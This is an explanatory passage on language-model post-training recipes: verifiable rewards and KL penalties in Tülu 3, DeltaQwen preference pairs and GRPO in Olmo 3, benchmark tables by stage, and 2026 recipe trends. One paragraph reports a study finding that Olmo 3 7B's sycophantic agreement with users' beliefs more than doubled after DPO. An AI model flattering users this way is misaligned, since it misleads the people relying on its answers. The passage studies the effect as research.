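Lambert and colleagues trained the final 8B model with a reward of $\alpha = 10$ for a correct answer and a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$. Under the formula for the optimal policy, these values multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by $e^{200}$, so the optimal policy is almost exactly the reference model with its wrong answers removed. If the reference model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the optimal policy's KL divergence from it is only $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$, and moving further earns no extra reward on that problem. In their experiments, runs that moved further from the starting model usually had lower average scores across all benchmarks.

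The gains were mostly on the tasks that the program checked. For the 8B model, the stage raised the score on GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, on MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 and on IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4, while the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The training problems came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, so some of the improvement comes from practice on similar problems, but the score on DeepMind Mathematics also rose, from 33.0 to 35.4. The 70B model's overall average didn't change.

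The team also tried adding a learned reward model's scores to the checkable reward, but the results were noisier than with the check alone and worse on GSM8K. They still used a reward model for PPO, whose value model worked best when it started as a copy of a general reward model. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, another Allen Institute model, the developers switched the last stage from PPO to GRPO, which has no value model, so that stage no longer needed a reward model (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

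When a program can verify the answer, the size and accuracy of a learned reward model don't matter much, and findings about them apply mainly to chat, style and safety. Zhu and colleagues found an exception in code, where training with a reward model produced better policies than training with test cases.

### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 Think writes a long passage of reasoning before it answers. Its developers created its preference pairs by applying Geng and colleagues' DeltaQwen recipe to 200,000 prompts. Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred answers, and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

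The developers chose this method because further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 3 32B's answers made the SFT model worse, while training it to prefer the same kind of answers over much weaker ones improved it. The benefit must therefore have come from the contrast rather than from imitating good answers. The report gives no scores for the failed fine-tuning, but the experiment isolates the effect of the contrast better than comparisons in which the preferred answers might have helped on their own.

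The reinforcement-learning stage builds on GRPO and uses about 105,000 prompts. Programs check the maths, coding and instruction-following answers. About a fifth of the prompts are general chat, for which Qwen 3 32B gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Qwen 3 32B also supplies the preferred answers for DPO. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage, including a longer reinforcement-learning run released as Olmo 3.1. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

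| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Average of all 17 benchmarks | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |
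| Average without IFEval and IFBench | 70.9 | 73.6 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

DPO adds 2.0 points, and the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning add 1.7. Without the two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, DPO adds 2.6 points and those 750 steps add only 0.5. The reinforcement-learning prompts used types of constraint drawn from IFEval and from IFBench's training set, so the large gains on those two benchmarks partly reflect training on similar tasks.

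Longer reinforcement learning improved maths further but erased DPO's 9.5-point gain on AlpacaEval 2. Repeated runs on that benchmark typically differ by a little over one point, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The developers had removed the KL penalty and report that this caused no overoptimization, but the AlpacaEval 2 scores suggest that a policy can still lose chat quality when most of its rewards are for something else.

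The developers found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Tülu 3's results on GSM8K were similar. Runs starting from the SFT and DPO models reached the same training reward, but the stronger starting model usually led to a better test score. Some of the benefit of preference training therefore appears only after the next stage.

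Preference data can cause harm that benchmark averages hide. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined Olmo 3 7B, whose DPO data combined 125,000 Qwen pairs with 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users' beliefs more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on only the Qwen pairs produced more sycophancy than training on only the GPT-judged pairs.

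### Recipes from 2026

Other developers put preference training after reinforcement learning. Mistral trained its Ministral 3 reasoning models with online DPO as a last stage, to improve conversation and instruction following, and strips out the reasoning before a reward model scores the answers. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the open model Apertus 1.5 8B also went through DPO after reinforcement learning, followed by a final alignment stage. Olmo 3's drop on AlpacaEval 2 suggests one reason for this order, which is that a late preference stage could restore chat quality. Only a comparison of both orders on the same model would show which is better.

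DeepSeek appears to have merged the reward model into the policy. A blog post by the vendor VESSL AI quotes DeepSeek's V4 report as describing a policy that grades its own answers during GRPO. If so, the reward model's size is no longer a separate choice, because the policy is the grader.

Lambert and Timbers (2026) argue in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three. In their account, open developers settled on supervised fine-tuning, DPO and checkable rewards in 2024, while closed developers used many stages of RLHF. By 2026, some developers were training several specialist models and merging them into one. This makes it even harder to tell how much the data, rewards and algorithm each contribute, because they can differ between specialists and the published scores usually cover only the merged model.
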